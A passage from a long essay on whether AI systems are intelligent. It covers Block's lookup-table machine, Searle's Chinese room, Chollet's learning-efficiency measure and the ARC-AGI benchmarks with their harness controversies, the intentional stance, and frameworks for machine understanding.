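That is a fair defence of a counterexample, but it leaves Block's readers without a test. They know what to say about the stored conversations and about the Martians, but real machines fall somewhere in between. At the end of his article, Block describes machines that do enormous amounts of processing and, he suspects, still don't think. One imitates a philosopher by computing the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. Another uses a theory of the philosopher's psychology to work out what he would say next.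 Block admits that he has no room to argue the point properly. If he is right, a machine can fail to be intelligent for reasons other than being too simple. He also doubts that such machines share any interesting kind of processing.

Block also faces the question of what he would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He compares this to teasing an atheist by asking what would follow if the atheist were God. God would then exist, but that is no reason to give up atheism. Similarly, if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in us, Block would have to call his machine intelligent if we turned out to be the same inside. He is betting that we are not, and thinks psychology already supports him overwhelmingly.

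### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's argument is better known than Block's and much broader. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a Yale program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A program of this kind could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story.

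Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to those he receives, recognising them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside are handing in stories and questions, or that he is handing back answers. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

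Searle's argument does not depend on the rules being simple. They could be as simple as Block's, "find this string in the list and copy the next line", or as elaborate as the best reasoning program anyone could write. Searle says that "whatever purely formal principles you put into the computer", they won't be enough for understanding, because a person could follow them without understanding anything. Block disagrees. In a similar example of his, a tiny Chinese speaker inside a robot's head follows a manual, and he thinks this robot has no thoughts of its own. But he adds that some systems in which a person does all the symbol shuffling *would* be intelligent, and that this depends on whether the causal relations among their internal states mirror those among ours.

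In terms of Marr's levels, Block looks for the difference in the procedure, while Searle looks for it in the physical parts. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he says we are such machines ourselves, and he allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff. But he holds that the stuff must have the power to cause understanding, as brain tissue does, and that a program cannot supply that power. Researchers who worked out exactly what a language model computes might therefore answer Block's question about it, but they could not answer Searle's, because he would raise the same objection to any computation they found.

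Searle's critics most often reply that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

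This answer assumes that nothing the man contains can understand something he doesn't. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by David Cole in which each of Cole's neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons might find it absurd that together they produce someone who understands English, yet they do. If neurons can be ignorant of what they jointly produce, so can a man who carries out millions of instructions. Cole's example therefore shows that the man's ignorance of Chinese leaves open whether the system he has memorised understands it.

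Another reply is similar to Chen and colleagues' later appeal to fairness: we know only from their behaviour that other people understand, so if a computer behaves equally well we should say that it understands too. Searle answers that his question is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He thinks it must be more than producing the right output by the right computation. He grants that it would be reasonable to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person if we knew nothing else about it. But he says we would stop doing so if we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did.

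That last step is convincing only if we already accept that a program can't be a way of thinking. Otherwise, learning that a program explains the robot's behaviour might be learning how the robot thinks. The success of language models can't settle this disagreement, because Searle's argument already assumes that the program answers perfectly. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* holds that language models have fatally undermined his argument, but if so, it must be because of how they work.

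### Knowing how a machine came to be

Several critics of Chen and colleagues took up these arguments in February 2026. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses them of begging the question and insists that what it would be for a machine to be intelligent is a separate question from how we could find out that it was. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their claim to functionalism. Functionalists, however, define a mental state by its causal role, which includes its effects on other states inside the system. They can therefore agree with Block about the stored conversations, because nothing in that machine has the causal role of a belief or a train of reasoning.

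Tim Maudlin made his comparison with imitation fruit in a comment he posted at Daily Nous and under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* He opens with a version of Block's machine, a lookup table large enough to handle any typed task, and says that nobody would call it intelligent. His point about considering where an answer came from applies to people too. An impressive answer is weaker evidence of intelligence if the person might have been looking at a phone, which is a modern version of the Jones story. Maudlin would more readily credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence than a computer, because the alien would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. He points out that present-day AI never grew up or went to school.

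These are facts about a system's history, and Block's cosmic accident shows that history isn't what finally matters. Two identical machines would be equally intelligent, however each came about. History can still be good evidence of what is going on inside, just as a shop's reputation for selling wax apples is evidence about an apple bought there, but biting into the apple gives better evidence. Maudlin's own rule is to use all available information, so he has to give weight to direct findings about a model's workings. Cameron Buckner says at Daily Nous that researchers can already attribute algorithm-like processing to language models by altering their internal activity and watching the effects.

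A commenter at Leiter Reports points out that companies no longer train language models only to continue human text. They also have models practise on new problems and reward correct answers. The fruit comparison works best for a model trained only to write as people do, because rewarding correct proofs trains a model to get the mathematics right, whether or not it sounds like a mathematician.

Maudlin told Daily Nous that no performance could by itself persuade him that a system is intelligent, and cited the lookup table as proof. He added that language models show that an unintelligent system can produce generally good outputs without being larger than the visible universe. But that assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point at issue. Although the lookup table proves that good output does not guarantee intelligence, it cannot show that a system that works in some other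 way lacks it.

Brian Leiter, the philosopher and legal scholar who runs the blog, used facts about training to predict a weakness in language models. Judges sometimes decide cases for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their published opinions. Language models learn from the opinions, so Leiter expects them to keep deciding cases more like law students than like judges. Another commenter answered that this would show ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. Block would probably agree. He answered the objection that his machine couldn't discuss the latest news by saying that an intelligent person who had spent the last twenty-five years on a desert island might not be able to either.

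### Pigeons and news sources

*Nature*, which had published Chen and colleagues' essay, also printed a short reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus then published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of mistaking ever better approximations of intelligence for the real thing, and say they should have known better from an old lesson in psychology. In the 1960s, Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't show that they could reason flexibly about people.

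The more recent evidence comes from a comparison of how humans and language models rate the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the humans often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even if the material contained explicit warnings of uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that the agreement hid a deep difference in how humans and models reached their judgements.

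They are probably right about that, but the researchers found the difference by looking at more of the behaviour, including confidence and stated reasons as well as ratings. Knowing when to withhold judgement is part of judging well, so a defender of general capability can count the models' overconfidence as a gap in their ability. Giving the pigeons other tasks would also reveal their limits. Neither example resembles Block's machine, whose behaviour has no gaps to find. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they say that similar behaviour gives "no insight" into whether the right processes lie behind it. A system that relied on surface patterns would probably fail more often as its tasks became more varied and less familiar, so continued success is some evidence that a system doesn't rely on them.

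Much of their reply is about how much ability is enough. They say that Chen and colleagues have watered down the original meaning of AGI, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which ignores mechanism altogether, as the standard to return to. They ask for reliability in new situations and for goals that a system pursues by itself, both of which could be shown in behaviour. They also play down the mathematics that models had done by early 2026, which included solutions to some of the problems left by Paul Erdős. They note that some of those problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were deep. That explanation does not fit the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude later that year, though his part in the work could still support their complaint that models depend on human guidance.

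The phrase "statistical approximation" covers both stored phrases and learned rules, so it doesn't identify a single mechanism. Block's argument counts only against systems that rely on stored phrases.

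## The case that efficient learning of new skills decides

Other critics think that a test score, however broad the test, leaves out what the system needed to reach it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that developers can give a machine almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or giving it enough practice, so we can't tell how intelligent a machine is from its skill alone. Chollet was then a researcher at Google and later co-founded ARC Prize, which took its definition of AGI from this argument.

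### How to buy skill

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 without most of the abilities people use to play, which include planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers in the 1970s had expected that a machine would need the whole range of rational thought to play well, but Deep Blue's makers learned little about human thought from building it. Chollet explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning and could have learned many other things instead. A chess program's engineers may have done the learning for it, and in that case, he says, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof.

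A system can also become skilled through extensive practice. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat some of the world's best players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. OpenAI Five had also learned only a reduced version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100.

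Chollet can use this to answer Chen and colleagues' point about two chess masters, one who learned slowly and one who learned fast. The two may play equally well, but most people would expect the faster learner to do better at an unfamiliar game.

### The measure

Chollet defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns what it already knows, plus its experience, into new skills. For a single task, his formula comes down to this:

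intelligence shown = (skill × novelty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Novelty, which Chollet calls "generalization difficulty", runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of a good solution still missing after combining what the system started with and the simplest program that performed perfectly in training. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contained at the start. Experience adds up the useful information that was new to the system at each step of its training, so when a slow learner has to see the same thing many times, each time adds to the total. Chollet measures all three by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter measured complexity. His full formula averages the result over many tasks and gives more weight to tasks that people value more.

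Suppose two programs learn the same unfamiliar card game and both reach a skill of 0.8. The game's novelty is 0.5, and each program began with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needed thirty rounds, which count as 0.3 of experience, and the second needed a million, which count as 3.9.

First program: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0

Second program: (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.1

The two programs play equally well, but the first scores ten times as high on intelligence. The real gap would probably be larger, because after a million rounds the second program would meet few new situations, and its novelty value would fall below 0.5. A third program, with the winning strategy written in by its author, would score close to zero because it would have nothing left to work out.

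Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's Υ. As a practical substitute, Chollet suggests choosing systems with similar starting knowledge, fixing a level of skill and seeing which system reaches it with the least experience.

Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's idea of a single scale for every possible agent. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest or play basketball, but they could not survive on Venus. Human minds are similarly adaptable within limits; most people, for example, cannot multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. Chollet would therefore measure machines against people, on tasks that people can learn. He presents his definition of intelligence as a useful one, not the only true one.

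### History instead of procedure

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) welcomes Chollet's definition as a shift from outcomes to processes, and hopes it will draw attention to the internal architecture of AI systems. But the process Chollet means is learning, and he measures it from outside. His formula uses how well a system performs, what it started with and how much it practised. Two systems that match on all of these get the same score, however each chooses its moves. Someone would have to examine the starting system to find out how much of the solution it contained, but would not need to find out how it used that information.

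Block's machine with stored conversations would score very low for learning efficiency, because its programmers put in every reply before the conversation began. Block judges it similarly because its processing is so simple, regardless of its history. Chollet attributes intelligence to whatever did the learning, not to a finished system of this kind, which he regards as the product.

That result is odd if the question is whether something thinks. An experienced doctor who diagnoses a routine case is thinking, although she learns almost nothing from it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself. Chollet's argument is convincing as a claim about evidence, because skill on a task that a system could not have prepared for is much better evidence of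 thought than the same skill on a task it has practised many times.

### Coloured grids

To test his idea, Chollet published a thousand puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver must work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before". In one puzzle, a red shape slides across until it touches a blue one. Another involves completing a symmetrical pattern. The puzzles use no words or facts about the world, only ideas that small children have, such as objects, small numbers, and inside and outside. Every puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some of the puzzles secret. A second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 and often combines several rules in one puzzle. People spend about thirty seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about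 five minutes on one from the second.

The best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. For years, larger language models made little difference. In 2024 the best competition score rose to 53.5%, after teams let their networks keep adjusting their weights on each new puzzle. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also began to do well. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% on the harder second version.

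Some small systems did surprisingly well for what they cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights and no prior training. It learns only from the puzzle it is solving, and it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half. On Chollet's measure, such a system deserves more credit than a giant model with the same score. But it can solve only these puzzles, which supports the criticism in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that Chollet's approach risks measuring skill at one type of puzzle.

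The puzzles also became more familiar to models than Chollet intended. ARC Prize gives models the grids as numbers and doesn't tell them which colour each number stands for. But when Chollet and colleagues checked the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, they found that it had written "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct codes. They concluded that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material in training. Even if nobody leaks the secret puzzles, a developer can train a model on very similar ones by having it invent millions of puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from those it got right. Chollet and colleagues could not say whether any company had done this on purpose, or how much it had raised the scores. A right answer also doesn't guarantee that the model found the intended rule, and researchers have audited the rules that models use on these puzzles.

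### Games without instructions

ARC Prize responded in March 2026 with a different kind of test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games. Each is played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, using a few keys and sometimes a mouse click. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In one game, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and then that the aim is to copy a picture in the corner. Each game has several levels, and the later ones depend on what the player learned earlier.

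The designers tried to make practice useless. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs. They published only 25 of the games and deliberately made the secret ones different.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize squares the ratio, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person could finish them all. The baseline for each level also comes only from people who completed it.

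At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings for the newer models' errors. The models often mistook a game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to complete despite this mistake, so completing it was poor evidence that Opus understood the game. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, and Opus kept clicking on the targets until it ran out of chances.

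In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. On the adapted set-up at maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Astra also invented its own shorthand to track objects, rules and plans. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz, and 100% on the adapted one.

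### Two scores for one model

The two set-ups differ in their harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote from one move to the next. The adapted harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when it grew too long.

OpenAI had pointed to this problem before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of the paint game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

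OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test at 99.9%, and many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objects that the two models had played under different conditions. With the adapted harness, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", which was 34 points more than it scored with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. But the title goes too far. The harness let Astra use abilities that Sol mostly lacked, and even three times Sol's score would be far below Astra's result.

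A model can't be tested on its own, because it needs software to supply the grid as input and pass its moves to the game. Evaluators therefore have to decide which software counts as part of the system they are judging.

In March, ARC Prize had refused, with good reason, to count scores from specially built harnesses. Researchers at Duke University had built one while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on yet another game Opus scored 0.0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a score obtained this way partly reflects the intelligence of the people who designed the harness.

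Chollet's formula counts anything a system has at the start as prior knowledge to the extent that it contains part of the solution. Software that preserves a model's own reasoning contains almost nothing about any particular game, whereas a harness with a strategy for exploring grid games may contain a lot. On this reasoning, the 99.9% is a fair figure to compare with human results, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The 62.7% is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the standard harness. ARC Prize now publishes both.

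The question is harder to answer for the results of the ARC Prize 2026 competition, announced on December 4. Competitors had to run their systems without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Tufa Labs had already won an award from ARC Prize in June for a small, freely available language model that played the games by writing and running its own code.

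*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes in detail another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a single graphics card. The model tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has rejected. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, but compressed it, adapted the software that runs it and trained it further on recordings of such agents at work. Frieder credits the result to many such choices together. The engineering is impressive for the money, but the entry was built for these tests, so its score is weaker evidence of how the same model would cope with something quite different.

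### What the action count leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting actions and leaves out the thinking a model does between them, which can be expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players less than $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The test also doesn't count what a model learned before it began to play. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach demands systems that learn from far less data than today's models need. By that standard, Astra's quick learning of a new game is less impressive, because Astra had already trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Vakde calls data efficiency the most important problem in AI, and considers even ARC-AGI-1 unsolved for systems that have to learn only from its thousand puzzles.

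People arguably had a head start too, from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Chollet answers that natural selection can pass only a little information into our genes, so we can't be born knowing very much. Even so, his measure is less demanding than Bach's. It barely penalises a system for knowledge that has nothing to do with the task, so whatever Astra has read about the French Revolution barely lowers its score. Chollet also says that our inborn strategies for learning should not count against us, because they are part of the intelligence he wants to measure. If Astra acquired good general strategies for learning during its training, it is hard to see why those should count against it.

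Practice on similar games would count against Astra. Marcus complains that outsiders know too little about the system, and unless they know what it practised on, they can't tell how new the games were to it.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone, though not AGI. That qualification could easily look like an excuse to people who had watched scores on a test rise from under 1% to 99.9% in six months. Chollet's 2019 paper quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck's observation that whenever a computer learned to do something impressive, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking".

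However, ARC Prize did not change its standard after seeing the result. In December 2024, Chollet had said that we would know AGI had arrived when people could no longer create tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The paper that launched ARC-AGI-3 called the gap between AI and humans "a moving target" that would need new tests. On this standard, a single test can rule out AGI but can't establish it. ARC Prize also gives reasons for caution. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks, and ARC Prize changed its rules in the models' favour when it agreed to publish scores from adapted harnesses.

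One weakness of Chollet's standard is that no result could prove a system had met it, since someone might always think of another task. But we can measure how long each new test stays difficult for AI systems. The first version of ARC lasted about five years and the third about six months. If designers keep needing more effort to find tasks that stay difficult for less time, that is good evidence that systems are getting closer to meeting the standard.

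The standard is also one-sided. It is easy to create tasks that are trivial for computers and hard for people, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Block's Martians might likewise fail at something every human child finds easy and still think well. So a system could fall short of AGI as ARC Prize defines it and still be intelligent.

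ARC Prize says it is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI). Few people picked at random could do either. If models fail those tests, they will no longer be failing at something ordinary people find easy, so ARC Prize will find it much harder to answer the charge of moving the goalposts.

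## The case that the question has no single answer

Rebecca Johnson complains that nobody has a stable definition of AGI. Researchers may only need to look for a better one, but some philosophers and scientists doubt that examining a machine could give a single answer to whether it is really intelligent. Some of them think the answer depends on how people come to talk about machines. Others say we credit anything with beliefs and understanding because doing so helps us predict it. Still others think "intelligent" covers several properties, that a system can have some without the others, and that we should ask about each one.

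### What people come to say

Turing called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he also forecast that by the end of the twentieth century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed enough for people to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) splits this into two forecasts, one about words and one about opinion.

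He thinks Turing's forecast about words has come true. Words often come to cover new things. In 1936 Turing used "computer" only for people who did calculations, but by 1950 he had to distinguish human computers from digital ones. "Think" may be changing in the same way, since millions of people consult chatbots as they would a knowledgeable friend, without asking whether the chatbot is intelligent. But educated opinion is still divided.

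Rapaport explains the division by describing two kinds of judge. A credulous judge has a friendly chat with the machine, or accepts the AI summary at the top of a Google search. An incredulous judge knows what to look for and probes hard. Rapaport once searched for the actor David Alan Grier and read in Google's summary that Grier was an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy. He was impressed until he checked and found two men of that name.

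Rapaport compares both kinds of judge to the judges in a television cooking contest. A judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that everyone else loves, so the loser is not necessarily a bad cook. A verdict of "intelligent" also depends partly on the person giving it. Turing made this point in 1948, when he wrote that one person might consider a machine intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, did not. So for Rapaport, the machine's inner workings don't matter to a judge who sees only its output.

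This account explains well how people come to call machines intelligent, but it doesn't establish whether they are right. Rapaport urges judges to err on the side of incredulity and lists eighteen things to look for, such as whether the machine makes plans, remembers what it has been told and cares about truth. The list is useful only if some verdicts are better than others, and something about the machine has to make them better. (Parts of the list have dated quickly. In January 2026 Rapaport saw no evidence that language models could make plans for themselves to carry out, but by September Astra was keeping track of its own plans in games it had never seen.) Turing, too, predicted that people would change how they spoke, but he didn't say that this would make machines think, and he had already dismissed settling the matter by opinion poll.

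The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and, as Shevlin (2026) notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, this difference doesn't matter in fluid mechanics. But people who argue about whether a submarine swims agree on how it moves and what it can do, so they are only choosing a word. With language models, people often disagree about how the models work and what they will do next, which a change in usage can't settle.

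### Beliefs that earn their keep

When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we assume that she wants to catch the bus, and we can predict that she will wave at the driver without knowing anything about her neurons. Daniel Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance", which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues apply this idea to chatbots in *Large Language Models* (2023). They argue that critics who say a model lacks "real" understanding are talking about mental states that nobody can observe in other people either. We attribute such states to each other because doing so is useful. It would not much help engineers landing a rover on Mars, who do better with physics. But nobody can work through billions of weights during a conversation, and thinking "it has confused two people with the same name"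 helps a user understand a chatbot's mistake and decide what to type next.

Van Dijk and colleagues explain this habit but say explicitly that they are not recommending it. They also point out that what is useful depends on one's purpose. Scientists may want an explanation that is simple, covers many cases and fits what other researchers have found about brains, so they may reasonably reject a description that works well for a helpdesk customer. On this view, the question of whether to say a model understands can have different answers for people who agree about everything it does.

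Dennett himself thought that talk of beliefs is useful because it picks out "real patterns" in behaviour, which someone who described only the physics would miss. We can therefore check a claim about what a system believes or intends, because a real pattern should keep predicting what the system does. Shevlin recalls an experiment in which Anthropic put a copy of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a vending-machine business in its offices. Claudius announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It had no body, so anyone who took this as a real intention would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

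The intentional stance is also harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the stance often helpful, but warns that a change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a systematic test. If a model acts as though it has a belief about some case, a single number for the strength of that belief should be enough to reconstruct its answers to several different questions about the case. For example, a model that put the chance of rain at 80% should also advise taking an umbrella and turn down an even bet that the day will be dry. The study found that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of the beliefs they seem to act on, especially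 in the most capable models. This supports predicting what models will do by attributing beliefs to them, at least in simple decision problems like these.

But Block's machine, which converses by looking up stored replies, would pass this kind of test too. Anyone who knew Aunt Bertha could predict its side of the conversation well, expecting it to say that it plays only whist and to turn down a game of poker. For the hour that the stored conversations last, the intentional stance works as well on the machine as it does on Bertha. If predictive value is all that having beliefs requires, the machine has Bertha's beliefs.

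The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that everyday psychology predicts people so well because beliefs are real structures in their brains, and he saw no reason to think its success was "obtained by cheating". Everyday psychology also predicts Block's machine, but in that case the success is obtained by cheating. Dennett himself seems to have thought that prediction was not enough, since his condition about how a system searches for its replies excludes the machine.

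A better way out is to ask whose beliefs explain the successful predictions. Shevlin observes that we can predict characters in novels and plays because the authors and actors who create them have minds and can work out how such a person would behave. Block's machine is like an enormous novel in which the team has written every possible turn of the conversation. The pattern in its replies is real, but it comes from Bertha and the team. This seems right, but we can say it only because we know how the replies got into the machine.

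Shevlin asks the same question about language models. If a model is only playing a part, something has to explain why the part is so predictable. Training on human writing explains a good deal, but it less convincingly explains how a model can take in new information and cooperate with other agents while keeping to consistent goals. He suggests that such models may have something like beliefs, which guide action and combine to give new conclusions as ours do, although many of them vanish when a conversation ends.

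### Three questions in place of one

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) discuss understanding, which many accounts of intelligence rely on. They would keep the word, but they want anyone who says that a machine understands something to specify which system they mean, what it is supposed to understand, and what they would count as understanding it. (Chen here is Huili Chen, and this article is separate from the *Nature* essay by Chen and Belkin.)

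Their main example compares two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of observed distances for certain times. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is about 9.8 metres per second per second. For a fall of two seconds, it gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, so a real object may fall less far, and LOOK-UP can be more accurate for the times it covers. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

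Suppose someone asks which program understands falling objects better. They might mean any of the following:

- Which gets more answers right on this test? LOOK-UP does.
- Which can predict the distance for a time that isn't in the table, such as two and a half seconds? EQUATION can, and gives about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry to return.
- Which has the closer connection with real falling objects? We can't tell yet. LOOK-UP's entries may be direct measurements, but we would have to find out where EQUATION got its formula.

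Two scientists could agree on all three answers and still disagree about which program "really" understands, because one cares about test scores and the other about what is inside. *Machine understanding* describes two main views of what understanding consists in. One is about what a system can do, and the other is about whether it has the right internal model, such as EQUATION's formula. Either view can add a requirement about history or experience. For example, an AI therapist might learn about a patient called Alex over many sessions. If sessions with a different but very similar Alex would have left it in exactly the same state, does it understand both of them, or only the one it has met? A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is usually means that the girl hasn't experienced it.

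Specifying the system matters just as much. It may be a trained model on its own, a model with tools, or a model and a person working together. Astra's two scores on ARC Prize's games belong to different systems in this sense, because the software around the model was different. Similarly, Alpöge and Claude together proved the Riemann hypothesis, but it is less clear what Claude could have done alone.

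Some evaluators avoid the word "intelligence" altogether. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, does so because it has no agreed definition and may bring in assumptions from biology. He uses "capability" instead, meaning "what the AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol". He is equally cautious about words like "intent", because many incompatible accounts of a system's internal workings can fit the same observations.

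### Where the ability belongs

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) also think that people ask the question about the wrong thing, but they present this as a claim about what intelligence is, not about how to use the word. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context. Similarly, a battery, a wire and a socket can light a bulb when connected, though none can do so alone.

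Barack and Jaegle describe three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto sets out from his Manhattan hotel for the Metropolitan Museum. He takes wrong turnings, but the streets form a grid, so he eventually gets there. Notto makes the same trip more reliably with the help of a notebook. Wotto loses his phone on a hike in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. They conclude that the street grid and the notebook are parts of the system that navigates.

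They acknowledge the objection that a plant needs carbon dioxide to make oxygen, but carbon dioxide is not part of the plant. They respond by excluding anything that an agent needs for every kind of task. Otto needs oxygen to play tennis as well as to find the museum, so the rule excludes oxygen but not the street grid, which he needs only for finding his way. But this rule has odd results, since it seems to make water part of a swimmer.

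If this view is right, ranking agents on a single scale makes little sense. Its proponents imagine a prehistoric master of stone axes and a man in the year 3000 who makes far better tools by pushing a few buttons, and they argue that neither is simply more intelligent than the other. A completely general intelligence would be impossible, and a test meant to measure one would only define another particular task, even if it used Legg and Hutter's infinite range of environments.

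All this helps in thinking about ability. An AI model with software that preserves its reasoning is rather like Notto with his notebook, and reporting what either can do without mentioning the help would be misleading. But all this is little help in deciding whether something thinks. Barack and Jaegle say that Wotto is not intelligent, meaning that he can't navigate. Yet he wants to get back to his car and knows that he has lost his phone, so he is certainly thinking.

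They also argue that intelligence can't be a mechanism, because people with different brains, or a person and an animal, may be equally good at a task. They don't think describing the mechanism more abstractly would help, since several abstract designs might produce equally intelligent behaviour. Block's answer to Dummett applies here too, since there can be many good designs and still be bad ones.

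### What the word was for

People often use "understands" to say how far they would trust someone in a new situation. A teacher who says that a pupil understands long division expects him to manage sums that aren't in the textbook. The word works well for pupils because people who get the answers right usually also know the method and can cope with new cases, but this may not be true of machines. *Machine understanding* gives the example of GPT-4, which scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A law graduate with that score probably has relevant experience and can apply what she knows to unfamiliar cases, but we can't assume either about a model.

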